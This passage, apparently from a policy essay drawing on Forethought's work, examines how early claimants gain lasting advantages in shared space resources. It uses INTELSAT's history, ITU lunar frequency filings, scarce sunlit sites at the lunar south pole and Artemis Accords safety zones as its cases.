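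The United States could have blocked this change, because the new agreement needed the approval of members holding two-thirds of the shares and the United States held more than half. It accepted the change partly because it already had what it wanted most. Forethought explains that the United States wanted a quick success in the space race and early control over the choice of satellites. It also wanted to keep the telephone company AT&T from building a private network that served only rich countries. It needed foreign governments' consent for ground stations and their votes for frequencies. All parties expected the American technological lead to shrink.

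This is good evidence that a leader will accept temporary terms when it needs partners and expects its advantage to shrink, but much weaker evidence about a leader whose advantage is growing. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might be less willing to make such a trade over AI if its dominance were increasing. An operator of self-copying mines also might not need foreign ground stations or customers. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* nevertheless draws heavily on INTELSAT for a joint AI project, and tries to avoid locking in major decisions. Terms for space resources would have to be in place while the leader still needed something from others, such as computer chips or launch sites.

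The renegotiation changed who controlled INTELSAT, but it did not make the consortium's claims to orbit temporary or require it to give up orbital positions. India and Indonesia later had trouble fitting their satellites around INTELSAT's. Even when the first users share ownership, those outside the group can face a well-established incumbent.

### Frequencies and sites on the Moon

Governments already have to decide how early users should share the Moon. ITU (2026) reports that ten countries have filed for radio frequencies for projects on or around it. The resolution that ITU members adopted in Doha on 26 November 2026 supports technical studies and information sharing but allocates no frequencies. The 2027 radio conference in Shanghai will consider new or modified allocations for communications on the Moon's surface and in lunar orbit.

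If the members apply the usual first-come rule to those bands, the ten countries could start ahead of the other 184. The members could instead set time limits or require shared channels now, while few operators have systems in place and reason to object. Governments made a similar early reservation for radio astronomy on the far side of the Moon, which is shielded from the Earth's transmissions. They agreed to protect it in the Radio Regulations decades before the first spacecraft landed there, and agreement was easy because the protection took nothing from anyone at the time.

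Ground near the Moon's south pole will be harder to share. The Moon's axis is tilted by only about 1.5 degrees, so the Sun there stays close to the horizon all year. Some high ridges get sunlight for most of the year, while the floors of nearby craters never get any and are cold enough to preserve ice. A base needs power and could turn ice into water, oxygen and rocket fuel, so the best sites are sunlit ridges next to dark craters. Some of the best-lit patches are only a few hundred metres across.

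Early users' towers can also shade later ones. With the Sun 1.5 degrees above the horizon, a solar tower 10 m high casts a shadow about 380 m long on level ground. The shadow turns through a full circle each month, so another panel at the same height nearby would lose power for part of that time. Taller towers catch more sunlight and would make more sites usable, though they also cast longer shadows. Spending money on them can relieve some of the scarcity, as better dishes do in the geostationary orbit.

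The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020, offer one way to handle such conflicts. More than fifty countries have since joined, but China and Russia have not. The Accords provide for safety zones around lunar operations. Others should give notice and coordinate before acting inside a zone, which lasts until the operation ends. The operator chooses the zone's size on scientific and engineering grounds, announces it, and is supposed to change it as the work changes.

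Supporters base the zones on the Outer Space Treaty's duties of due regard and consultation. Distance also reduces the risk of damage, because a landing rocket throws dust and rock outwards at high speed. NASA has recommended that visitors land at least 2 km from the Apollo sites. Critics reply that whoever lands first draws the boundary, and that a zone could become the kind of appropriation the treaty forbids.

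Both sides have a point, and how much a zone restricts others depends on the site. A zone with a radius of 2 km covers about 12.6 square kilometres. On an open plain this would inconvenience hardly anyone, but at the pole it could contain an entire sunlit ridge. The Accords say that signatories should respect free access to all areas, and a country that has not signed has no obligations regarding a zone beyond those already in the treaty. But a right to enter is of little use to a newcomer that cannot land safely or get enough sunlight.

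The promised end date also does little to limit a permanent base, since the zone can last fifty years if the operation does. A stricter rule could give each zone a fixed term, require independent review of its size, and oblige the first user to share landing pads or power when the term ends. The United States and China would both have to accept this rule, since both plan bases near the south pole. The Accords bind neither country, and China has not signed them.
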